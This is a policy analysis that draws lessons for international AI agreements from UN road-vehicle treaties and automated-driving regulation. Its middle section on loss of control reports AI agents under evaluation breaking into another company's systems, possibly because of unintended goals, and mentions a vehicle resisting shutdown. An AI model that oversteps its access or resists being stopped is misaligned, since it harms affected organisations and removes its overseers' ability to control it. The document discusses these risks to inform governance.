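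An AI agreement will probably need effective verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. A US objection helped keep inspections out. The US government rejected one proposed verification method partly because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. AI developers would probably share that worry.

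Inspections alone have not been enough. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors established the violation only afterward. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. An agreement between two rivals can therefore fail over an unrelated dispute.

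Wasil and colleagues also found that these agreements give extra weight to the countries with the most advanced technology. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear industries. The agreements also reward members. The IAEA helps them use nuclear energy peacefully, and the chemical weapons organisation supports peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement might offer access to safe applications, although this would appeal more to countries without leading AI companies than to those with them.

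Five case studies cannot show that verification caused governments to comply, since governments may accept inspections mainly when they already intend to comply. Limiting a study to security agreements also makes it likely to find that inspection and enforcement matter most, because those agreements require countries to give up weapons.

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization, the UN agencies that set safety standards for aircraft and ships. Airlines and shipowners need access to foreign airports and ports, and governments use that need to enforce the standards. The United States restricts service by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of ICAO's standards, and port authorities can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies.

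The road agreements are closer to this second group. They also depend on companies' wish to sell or operate abroad and leave most enforcement to national authorities. However, aircraft and ships routinely cross borders, while most robotaxis stay within one city, so governments could tolerate more disagreement about driverless vehicles than about aircraft.

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these practices may not be enough for more capable and autonomous agents. The 2026 vehicle rules include all three practices in some form, so the same caution applies to using those rules as a model for AI agreements.

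### AI questions that the road case fits well

The road example is most useful for agreements on the ordinary product safety of AI. Companies sell AI systems that screen job applicants or help doctors interpret scans, and regulators abroad must decide whether to trust the checks done in the company's home country. As with a car, the product has a fairly clear purpose, the company wants access to the market, and most failures harm a limited number of people. Governments could agree on what evidence a company must supply and accept one another's approvals.

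The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) counts more than 7,900 documented AI incidents worldwide in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. More than 60 per cent concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, and a count of incidents is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

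AI agents that act across borders raise some of the same questions as the Einride truck that drove from Norway to Sweden, including who is responsible for what the agent does and whether one country should rely on another's approval. The rule in Article 34bis that a system must comply with the law of the place where it operates is a sensible starting point.

Rules that depend on location would be harder to apply to an AI agent than to a truck, which is in one country at a time. An agent might run on a server in Ireland, take instructions from a user in Brazil and make a purchase on a Japanese website within a few seconds. Governments would have to agree on which of these places counts. One option is to follow the EU's AI Act, which applies to foreign providers when their systems' results affect people in the EU, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain. If every country did the same, one agent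 might have to comply with dozens of laws at once. Common vehicle regulations were meant to solve this kind of problem.

### AI questions that the road case fits badly

Road treaties are a poor guide to agreements on preventing catastrophic misuse of AI. Countries can recognise each other's vehicle approvals partly because a mistaken approval does limited damage before regulators notice. If one lax authority approved the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, every country would be exposed, including those that had refused to recognise the approval. An agreement on such models would therefore have to raise the standards of the weakest authority.

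Vehicle rules are also a poor guide to loss of control, which the UN panel defines as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The rules assume that an automated taxi will stop when its safety functions trigger a stop. They cover faults and bad weather at length, but do not need to cover a taxi that tries to avoid being switched off.

The panel gave two explanations for an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The more immediate explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. If that is all that happened, the incident resembles a vehicle fault, and audits and incident reports could do much to prevent another. The more worrying explanation is that training gave the agents goals that nobody intended. In that case, the developer might pass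 an audit of its procedures and still have a dangerous agent. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The incident also shows a timing problem. Type approval happens before a manufacturer sells a vehicle, and until then the vehicle is mostly in a laboratory, on a test track or in a supervised trial. The agents, however, did their damage during an evaluation, so rules that apply only once a company releases a model would come too late for such cases. The Council of Europe's convention might also come too late, because it has an exclusion for research.

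Agreements on military AI resemble vehicle rules the least. When a government approves driverless taxis too readily, its own residents bear most of the risk, so other governments can leave the decision to it. But a government that secretly trains a more capable military model may put its rivals at a disadvantage they cannot easily reverse. Its rivals would therefore want proof of compliance before accepting limits themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile facilities.

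## How long did the process take, and would AI allow as much time?

By the time UN Regulation 185 takes effect, probably in January 2027, governments will have spent about 25 years discussing automated driving in Geneva. Required waiting periods account for about four of those years. For most of the rest, governments were either working out what they could agree on or had little reason to hurry because the vehicles weren't ready.

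### Dates from 2001 to 2027

Smith traces the subject on WP.1's agenda to the beginning of the century and cites the report of a session in September 2001.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | WP.1 session that Smith cites as an early discussion |
| March 2014 | WP.1 approves Article 8(5bis), on driver assistance |
| September 2014 | Secretary-General circulates Article 8(5bis) |
| March 2016 | Article 8(5bis) takes effect |
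| September 2018 | WP.1 adopts its non-binding resolution |
| June 2020 | WP.29 adopts Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping |
| September 2020 | WP.1 adopts Article 34bis, on driverless vehicles |
| January 2021 | Regulation 157 takes effect; Secretary-General circulates Article 34bis |
| July 2022 | Article 34bis takes effect |
| June 2024 | WP.29 adopts guidelines for automated driving systems |
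| January 2026 | GRVA adopts the two draft regulations |
| June 2026 | Governments vote for both |
| July 2026 | Secretary-General circulates Regulation 185 |
| January 2027 | Regulation 185 expected to take effect |

Twelve and a half years passed before WP.1 approved its first text on the subject, according to UNECE's *Report of the 68th session of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety* (2014). The time after each agreement is easier to measure, because Verdragenbank's *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* (2014) and *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021) give the dates for the two amendments, and a United Nations treaty record (2020) gives those for Regulation 157.

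| Text | From agreement to circulation | Required wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(5bis) | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Article 34bis | 4 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| Regulation 157 | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| Regulation 185 | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months (expected) |

The 18 months under the Vienna Convention must pass in full even if no government objects. The Secretary-General circulated another set of amendments on 9 August 2023, and a year later no government had rejected them, according to the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024). They still could not take effect until February 2025.

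Abolishing these waits would not have brought the 2026 rules forward by four years, because the working groups kept drafting while the periods ran.

### When the June 2026 rules take effect

Press reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News expected them to be in force within about a month. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, gave late July 2026. The Straits Times gave January 2027. Much of the confusion probably arose because governments had adopted two texts under two treaties.

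The Global Technical Regulation was established on 24 June 2026, because Article 6 of the 1998 Agreement, in the United Nations text, counts such a regulation as established on the day of the vote. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) was right to predict that it would come into effect immediately, but only formally, since no manufacturer has to follow it until a government writes it into domestic law.

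Governments that voted for it have no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Any still undecided after a year must report on their progress within 60 days, so the first reports would be due in August 2027.

In Canada, for example, the transport department has to put the text into national safety standards, and the provinces have to deal with licensing, insurance and traffic law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expected the global text to take effect about a month after formal notification, but the 1998 Agreement contains no such waiting period.

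Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, takes effect later, probably on 30 January 2027. Its six-month objection period began with the United Nations notice of 30 July. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so it is unlikely that more than a fifth will object.

### Why agreement took so long

WP.1 decides by consensus, and its members disagreed about whether Article 8 needed amending at all. Miodrag Pesut, a UNECE official, reported in *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (2014) that in early March 2014 there was still no consensus on how to amend it. Some governments wanted no change, while others wanted to refer to the technical regulations or define driver assistance systems. WP.1 approved a compromise later that month, so the drafting went quickly once governments knew what kind of text they could all accept.

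They then took until December 2019 to find a compromise on driverless vehicles, and another nine months to adopt it. It probably took this long mainly because they disagreed about what the driver rule meant.

A consensus rule can also discourage casual vetoes. Under the 1998 Agreement, one objection blocks a Global Technical Regulation, but the objecting government must explain its objection in writing within 60 days. If it doesn't, its vote counts as a vote in favour.

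WP.1 also had limited time and expertise. UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety* (2001) lists 19 governments as attending the September session. The chairman and both vice-chairmen were absent. Delegates discussed roundabouts, blue parking lines and driving permits, and postponed the discussion of tunnel safety because they had only part of the experts' report in English.

There was broad agreement that the Vienna Convention needed a rule on drivers' use of mobile phones. An amendment discouraging activities other than driving took effect four and a half years later, in March 2006. Amending the convention was therefore slow even on a subject much less difficult than automated driving.

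WP.29 could draw on more technical staff but had a larger job. In March 2022 it gave its working parties a year to search the existing regulations for provisions that assumed a human driver. In November 2025 it refused to postpone the June 2026 deadline for amending the regulations. The European Commission suggested that individual governments submit proposals directly if necessary, and one working party adopted 18 amendments at its December session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A firm deadline seems to have helped, at least once governments agreed on the aim.

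Finally, the technology was late, as GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, acknowledged in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). According to session notes in UNECE's *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), the United States told WP.29 as late as 2022 that draft guidelines on what automated vehicles should be able to do were not mature enough to become an official document.

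It is hard to blame the delay on treaty procedure alone. The United States needed no amendment to allow driverless taxis, yet Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. If treaty procedure had been the main obstacle, large American fleets should have appeared much earlier. An amendment to the Vienna Convention in 2005 would have permitted vehicles that nobody could yet build.

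The delays may also have reinforced each other. Delegates had little reason to compromise while there were no working vehicles, and companies may have invested less in Europe because the law was unclear. The dates can't show how large either effect was.

### National laws and robotaxi fleets in the meantime

Some governments legislated without waiting for the treaties. In 2017, 15 months after Article 8(5bis) took effect, Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to let a driver turn away from the road while an automated system drove, as long as the driver could take over. But Germany's next law, in July 2021, came into force a year before Article 34bis did, though after WP.1 had agreed on the text. It allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

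Japan, which belongs only to the Geneva Convention, began allowing driverless services under permits in April 2023. The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Commercial fleets grew fastest in China and the United States, both outside the Vienna Convention. In 2025 the two countries had 8,000 robotaxis operating in more than two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times. The agency expects between 700,000 and three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. By November 2026 Waymo alone was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

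National and state authorities can also react much faster than treaty bodies. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month, after several drove into an area closed for construction.

Early national action seems to have helped governments agree on how safe a vehicle must be. The European Commission told WP.29 in March 2022 that it had drawn on the draft international guidelines for its own legislation. British law and the 2026 rules both compare the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver, a standard Regulation 157 had already used. In January 2026 China's delegate said the country's regulation was based on the draft global text, according to session notes in UNECE's *DSSAD*.

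But national laws can also make differences permanent. China's standard covers the core of the global text and adds rules on training users and a uniform set of test scenarios, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). German law replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, while UK law replaces the driver with a responsible company. A common rule would now require at least one of these countries to change a law that companies already rely on.

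Governments also negotiate to protect the laws they have. The Department for Transport wrote that the United Kingdom had proposed a draft of Article 34bis "which suited our requirements". Because the article let each country set its own rules within its territory, it did little to make their laws more alike.

This suggests, from only a few examples, that national AI laws are more likely to help an agreement if governments write them from a shared draft.

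### How far AI could move during an 18-month wait

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 47-fold (13^1.5) over an 18-month wait.

Suppose a dangerous use of AI costs a million dollars, so only large organisations can afford it, and governments circulate a proposed limit on it. When the limit takes effect 18 months later, the same use would cost about 21,000 dollars. Regulators who had planned to watch a few dozen organisations might have to watch thousands.

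The figure is an average, and individual tests differ widely. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The trend could also slow. The figure measures the cost of using an existing ability, but new models may also have abilities that the drafters did not consider.

If governments approved an AI amendment in December 2026 and it moved at the speed of the two Vienna amendments, it would take effect in late 2028. Several forecasters expect very large changes by then. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless progress was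 deliberately and substantially slowed.

Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

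These forecasts use different definitions, and forecasters change their minds quickly. Before November, even the AI Futures Project author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. The forecasts could be wrong, as predictions about driverless cars were for a decade, but choosing a two-year procedure on that assumption would be risky.

Delay also has a different effect in the two cases. Under the strict reading of the driver rule, driverless vehicles stayed illegal until governments amended the treaty, so a slow procedure kept the more cautious rule in place for longer. If governments are negotiating a limit on AI development, companies can continue until the limit takes effect.

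### Ways to go faster

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it formally binds them. Syria did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international inspectors were in Damascus two weeks before the convention took effect for the country.

One drawback of applying a treaty provisionally is legal uncertainty. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on that provisional application to order Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and years of litigation followed. Provisional application also lets a government take on obligations before its parliament has approved them, and a government can usually end provisional application more easily than full membership.

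A shorter objection period is simpler, and the 1958 Agreement already uses one of six months for new Regulations. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of an Amendment to Schedule 5 of the Agreement* (2025) shows that a change to one of that agreement's schedules needed six months without objection and another three before taking effect. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would fall about sevenfold in those nine months, instead of 47-fold in 18 months.

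But parliaments would have less time. The British government presented Article 34bis to Parliament nine months after it was circulated, when a six-month deadline would already have passed. Governments might also want a stronger veto in return for a shorter deadline. The 1998 Agreement allows amendments to its own text in nine months, but a single objection blocks them.

Interim guidance avoids the formal wait. WP.29 adopted guidelines for automated driving systems in June 2024, and the drafters of the 2026 rules incorporated them, according to All About Industries. Governments could therefore use much of the content two years before the vote. However, guidance is not binding, and agreeing on it still takes time. More than two years passed between the American objection to the draft guidelines in March 2022 and the adoption of guidelines in 2024.

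None of these methods does much to shorten the years before agreement, which were the longest part of the process, but a standing group of experts could help. In March 2024 WP.29 gave the job of drafting the automated driving rules to a group led by Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. GRVA adopted the group's drafts 22 months later. Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, but the carmakers' association OICA still thought GRVA had created the basis for certification "in a short time". By May 2026 GRVA had reached its seventeenth workshop on the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and wanted to extend the group's mandate for another three years.

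Such a group needs experts who can meet every few weeks, which favours rich countries and industry. Carmakers' associations and standards bodies, including OICA and SAE International, provided this group's secretaries. In an AI group, many of the people with the necessary knowledge would work for the companies the rules are meant to restrain.

Negotiators also have a reason not to hurry, because rules written early can become outdated. WP.29 wrote Regulation 157 early, and the United Nations lists eleven notices of amendments to it between October 2021 and January 2026. The 2026 rules may also become outdated. Sandhu and colleagues point out that they assume a vehicle's software will not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives. If manufacturers later find a safe way to let software do this, the rules will hinder its use. The FIA has called the rules the beginning of an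 evolving framework.

The argument for waiting is strongest when a rule will be hard to change. Governments had to revise Regulation 157 often, but they could do so without reopening a convention, and meanwhile they had a common rule for vehicles that were ready for sale. If they had written its original limit of 60 km/h into the Vienna Convention, each change to the limit would have taken at least 18 months to take effect after they agreed on it.

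## Which forum should negotiate and host an agreement?

WP.29 can revise Regulation 157 without WP.1's consent because the two bodies oversee different treaties. This split let vehicle engineers keep drafting while WP.1 argued about the driver rule, but it also left smaller problems unresolved for years. Governments planning an AI agreement have a similar choice. They could give the work to one central organisation, divide it among several linked ones, or start with a small group of countries that lead in AI.

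### How WP.1 and WP.29 divided the work

WP.1 could settle whether a moving vehicle needs a driver and what a driver may do while a system is driving. WP.29 could settle how safely the system must drive and what evidence the manufacturer has to supply.

Article 34bis connects the two subjects because a vehicle using an automated driving system counts as having a driver only if the system meets the technical rules. WP.1 did not have to write those rules or wait for WP.29 to finish them, because countries could use their own rules where no international rule applied. The article took effect almost four years before WP.29 adopted its rules for driverless vehicles.

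WP.29 depended more on WP.1 for level 3 systems, because it could regulate the system but not whether the driver could read emails while using it. A car that drives itself in a traffic jam is of little use if traffic law forbids its driver to look away. GlobalAutoRegs lists exchanges between the two bodies, including a 2017 presentation by the carmakers' association OICA on what else drivers might do during automated driving. France, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom submitted a paper to WP.1 on the same question in 2018.

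The longest delay was in amending the rules on lamps. By 2011 governments had a paper on conflicts between the Vienna Convention's lighting rules and those in the UN Regulations. They had agreed on a text by July 2018, but Germany and Slovakia proposed changes to it the next year. The resulting amendments could not take effect until February 2025. The delay probably did limited harm, because the 2016 amendment already treated vehicle systems that met the UN Regulations as meeting the convention's technical conditions.

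WP.1 and WP.29 never had a permanent joint committee for automated driving. WP.29 received a proposal for a joint task force in 2015, and the two bodies held a joint event in February 2019. In June 2023 they still had no settled procedure for coordinating, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Structuring of activities for coordination between WP.1 and WP.29* (2023). GRVA's chair proposed a procedure, but Canada wanted joint workshops only where there was a specific need, and the United States wanted ground rules for communication without a list of topics. WP.29 postponed the matter until November.

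Some of the trouble was inside governments. OICA, an industry association, suggested in April 2024 that countries with delegations in both WP.1 and WP.29 should make their positions consistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Structuring of activities supporting coordination between WP.1 and WP.29* (2024). Transport ministries and vehicle authorities probably did not always agree, since OICA would otherwise have had little reason to suggest this.

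The overlap has come up again with marker lamps, which tell other road users that a vehicle is driving itself. WP.29's lighting experts can specify the lamps' brightness and position, but people on the street also have to understand what the colour means. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting WP.1. One draft avoids part of the problem by letting each country decide whether the lamps are used. They would come on automatically where required and stay off where prohibited.

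### The two votes of 24 June 2026

Governments adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems on the same day. The vote counts below come from The Straits Times, and the voting rules come from the Council of the EU.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Votes in favour | More than half of the 62 parties | 13 countries |
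| Votes against | None | None |
| Required | Qualified majority of those voting | Consensus of those voting |
| United States and China | Not parties, so no vote | Voted in favour |
| Duty to accept foreign approvals | Yes, for parties that apply it | None |

The two treaties needed separate texts. A UN Regulation sets out how an authority approves a vehicle, but the American regulator does not approve vehicles before sale. Under a Global Technical Regulation, each country decides how to certify compliance. GRVA's chair therefore proposed in late 2023 that experts write both texts together by 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidelines that preceded these texts were already meant to suit parties to either treaty.

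Thirteen votes are few for a rule that governments call global, but turnout was similar in June 2018, when 12 of the 36 parties to the 1998 Agreement attended, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1998 Agreement* (2018). A quorum is half of the parties, with the European Union and its member states counted as one (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020). In 2018 the EU represented 15 members, so the 36 parties counted as 21 and a quorum was 11. If the United Kingdom's departure is the only change to that group, the 40 parties of 2026 count as 26, and 13 are exactly enough for a quorum.

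Unanimous votes are not unusual in WP.29 either. In 2021, for example, all 36 parties present voted for a change to a headlamp regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Governments mostly settle their differences in the working parties and bring a text to a vote only when they expect it to pass.

The second text gave the United States and China a vote, and also a veto because the 1998 Agreement requires consensus. Since the two texts are nearly the same, both countries could also influence the Regulation that European and Japanese authorities will apply, without having to accept any foreign approvals themselves. That influence is valuable to a Chinese company that hopes to sell robotaxis in Europe.

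China, which is a vice-chair of GRVA, used the opportunity. Its industry ministry said that China had led the drafting of the core contents, shared data from testing and real-world use, and submitted dozens of technical proposals, according to Xinhua. The ministry has reason to emphasise China's role, but GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, also called it "significant and constructive" in an interview with Xinhua.

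The second text does not provide for mutual recognition, so a Japanese company with a driverless shuttle approved under Regulation 185 would still have to certify it under federal standards in the United States. In China, the shuttle would have to meet a planned national standard. Officials had finished drafting that standard and sent it for approval by June 2026, according to TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the industry ministry. Because the standard adds its own uniform test scenarios, the company may have to run tests that no other country requires. It could probably reuse much of its evidence, so the common text still saves it some work.

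OICA told WP.29 in March that the outcome bridged the two agreements and their different ways of certifying vehicles, but also asked for more harmonisation in how countries allow the technology to be used. The expert group that wrote the two texts has asked to keep amending them together, with final drafts due by January 2029. This should keep the two international texts aligned, even if national rules diverge.

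### Who has influence in Geneva?

Carmakers cannot vote, but they know more than most regulators about how automated vehicles work, and experts settle nearly every line of the text before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs lists the papers submitted to WP.29's group on artificial intelligence up to early June 2026. Those with a named submitter come mostly from the governments of rich countries and China, associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, and standards bodies. No paper is listed as coming from an African or Latin American government, and none obviously comes from a group representing pedestrians or cyclists.

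The usual criticism of such arrangements is that an industry can capture its regulator. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that a single central body can make capture easier, because lobbyists need to influence only that body. But they add that when there are many bodies, powerful groups can send people to all of them while smaller groups cannot. The road case fits the second warning better. OICA addressed its 2013 proposal on the driver's duty of control to both WP.1 and WP.29, and few organisations representing road users could have followed both bodies for the next thirteen years.

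The argument for involving industry is that regulators need its knowledge and governments still decide. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told the news agency AFP that bringing in all the major car markets had not weakened the safety requirements, but he was defending his own group's work. The January draft's clause on collisions is better evidence, because American carmakers called it unachievable. They evidently did not get everything they wanted, although that does not show how strict the rules would have been without them.

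The European Union has the most votes under the 1958 Agreement. All 27 of its members belong to it and vote for a position they have agreed beforehand. In a vote of 36 parties, like the one on headlamps, they would have three-quarters of the votes, enough to block any proposal. Other governments therefore need to persuade the EU before the session, because its delegates have little freedom to change position during it. The EU's numbers matter less under the 1998 Agreement, where any party can block a text by objecting.

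Poorer countries can attend but seldom lead. Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States led the group that wrote the June 2026 rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts from five of these six, joined by OICA, told GRVA in May that they had deliberately tried to ensure inclusiveness and geographical balance. This claim would be more convincing if it came from countries outside the leadership.

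WP.1 and WP.29 have made some efforts to widen participation. WP.1 held a special session in Bangkok in June 2025. Another expert group under WP.29 produced a resolution on importing and exporting used vehicles, with minimum safety and environmental requirements. Many poorer countries import most of their cars second-hand, so these requirements probably matter more to them at present than robotaxis do.

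Outside groups can sometimes get a hearing. The experts discussed Sentient Futures' proposal on animals a month before the vote and agreed to return to it in Brussels in July. Groups can also comment through national consultations. Consumer Reports could comment on the global text because the United States published the draft at home.

### WP.29's working group on artificial intelligence

In March 2025 the United Kingdom, also speaking for Germany, proposed that WP.29 set up an informal working group on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) gives the reasons. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies had developed the AI. Governments were also writing general AI laws region by region, and these might not suit vehicles.

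The group's first task was to review existing research, standards and laws. It was then to write guidance on best practice, report back to WP.29 and consider whether more work was needed. Canada, China, the EU, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the proposal. The EU insisted that the results should not prejudge whether governments needed binding rules later.

The United States wanted the group's leadership to reflect WP.29's global membership. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chairs come from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, and the secretaries come from SAE, IEEE (an engineering association) and CITA (which represents vehicle inspection organisations).

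A year later the group had lowered its ambitions. Under the revised mandate in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026), it would write a reference document with guiding questions and answers instead of best-practice guidance. The European Commission asked whether this would still meet governments' needs, and whether the group just needed more time. Others thought the original one-year plan had been too ambitious. Sweden accepted the new mandate but said somebody would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI.

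The draft of May 2026 contains a catalogue of risks over the life of an AI system, with examples of how to manage each. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Poor documentation or governance |
| Specification | A wrong definition of what the system is for |
| Model and training | Behaviour that nobody can explain; lack of robustness |
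| Data management | Tampering with training data; data that no longer resembles real traffic |
| Verification and validation | Tests that cover too few situations |
| Operation | Changes in the world after launch; failures that go undetected |

For example, a company might train a system to recognise cyclists before electric scooters become common. The system could pass every test and later become less safe, even with no change to its software. The group took its examples of good practice partly from existing safety standards and the UN Regulations on cybersecurity and software updates.

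The experts then had trouble deciding what to cover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, at a June meeting in London they limited the main examples to driving functions and removed the section on other uses. In July the chairs offered a new version to fix the draft's structural shortcomings, and by late August the assessment of drivers had been restored in an annex. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by a year and, GlobalAutoRegs reports, now expects a formal document in June 2027, 27 months after the original proposal.

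That is slow for a non-binding document. But the group has the European Union, the United States and China working on the same text, and it is writing for officials who already approve vehicles and can put the questions to manufacturers. A new AI organisation would have to find both the expertise and the officials.

The group's main limitation is its narrow subject. All six categories concern AI that works badly in a vehicle, not people misusing a powerful model or an agent that resists control. If a carmaker built its driving software on another company's general-purpose model, WP.29 could require evidence about the car but would have no authority over the model's other uses.

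### The case for one central body

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

A central body can have more power over governments and other organisations. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A central body can also prevent contradictions between agreements. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, until governments amended it. A single body also costs less to attend, which matters most to poor countries and civil society. WP.29's AI group alone scheduled meetings in London, Tokyo and Washington within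 eight months.

The main argument against centralisation is that large institutions take a long time to create and are hard to change. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce agreement on cuts of 38 per cent. The later talks also covered other subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the difference. A central AI body that failed might also discourage governments from trying again, and one that survived without achieving much could block better efforts.

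A single organisation for automated vehicles would probably have corrected the lighting rules sooner, but it would still have faced the dispute over Article 8, because the disagreement was between governments, not between WP.1 and WP.29. It might also have delayed the technical rules, because in a combined negotiation a government that disliked the proposed driver clause could have held up Regulation 157 to get a better clause. The order of adoption supports this inference, since WP.29 adopted Regulation 157 before WP.1 adopted Article 34bis.

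### The case for several linked bodies

Existing organisations can start work sooner than a new one and already understand their industries. Cihon and colleagues list the update of the Vienna Convention among many AI-related efforts in separate institutions, including aviation, shipping and labour organisations. They recommend monitoring whether these efforts form a workable system on their own or prove inadequate.

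For road vehicles, the bodies involved mostly organised themselves. The best link between them was legal, because the Vienna Convention refers to technical rules written elsewhere, and new versions of those rules apply without another amendment. Meetings and joint events seem to have contributed less. An AI treaty could similarly refer to rules from the bodies responsible for vehicles, aircraft or medical devices, and leave each body to update its own.

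Linked bodies work less well when countries can choose the weakest obligation. The United States and China took part through the looser of the two construction agreements. This is a mild form of forum shopping, and it does little harm with cars because any country can turn away a vehicle it distrusts. If AI developers' home governments could choose between a strict and a loose agreement to limit dangerous models, the strict one might bind only countries that have no such models.

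General-purpose models also extend beyond the remit of any organisation that covers one industry. WP.29 can examine how a driving system behaves at a junction, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the underlying model could help somebody attack a power grid. One body would have to be responsible for the model itself, and the others could then rely on its findings.

### The case for a small group of leading states

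Every treaty involves a trade-off between the number of members and the strictness of its rules. Cihon and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators weakened the legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval. The United States later left anyway. A smaller group can agree on stricter rules and admit others later. It could also split the questions into separate treaties, so that a powerful country that refuses the full package might still join some of them.

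Five governments and the European Commission led the drafting of the road rules, and dozens of countries then voted on them. The drafters had reason to consider those countries' interests, because the text needed their votes and a Regulation is worth more when more countries apply it.

The United States and China would have to be in any group that negotiates a limit on the most capable AI models, since most of the leading developers are there. The two could begin talks without a new organisation, and neither would accept a limit that the other had refused. But they could agree on rules that mainly protect their own companies, or stop cooperating because of an unrelated dispute.

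Countries outside the group would have less protection than they do in WP.29, because they cannot keep out the effects of a dangerous AI model the way they can keep out a vehicle. That is a good reason to let them see drafts, send experts and propose changes before the leading states settle the text.

The road case most supports a small drafting group inside a standing body that any country can join, with sector bodies keeping responsibility for products such as cars. It gives much less support to one organisation for all of AI. But WP.29 had used the first arrangement for years to work on rules that helped companies sell vehicles. A body negotiating limits on AI would need the leading states to agree to restrain companies they want to succeed, and WP.29's history offers little evidence on how to do that.

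## Which rules belong in the treaty and which in technical annexes?

The road treaties contain general duties that governments expect to keep for decades, while technical regulations contain the speeds, distances and tests that need regular revision. Governments could therefore more than double the top speed allowed for one kind of automated driving without changing either traffic convention. An AI agreement could divide its rules in the same way, but its annex would need better protection against weakening than the vehicle regulations have.

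### A duty, a deeming clause and a regulation

The Vienna Convention's rules on automation have three layers: a short duty, a clause that treats the duty as met under certain conditions, and separate technical regulations, which engineers can make as detailed as they need.

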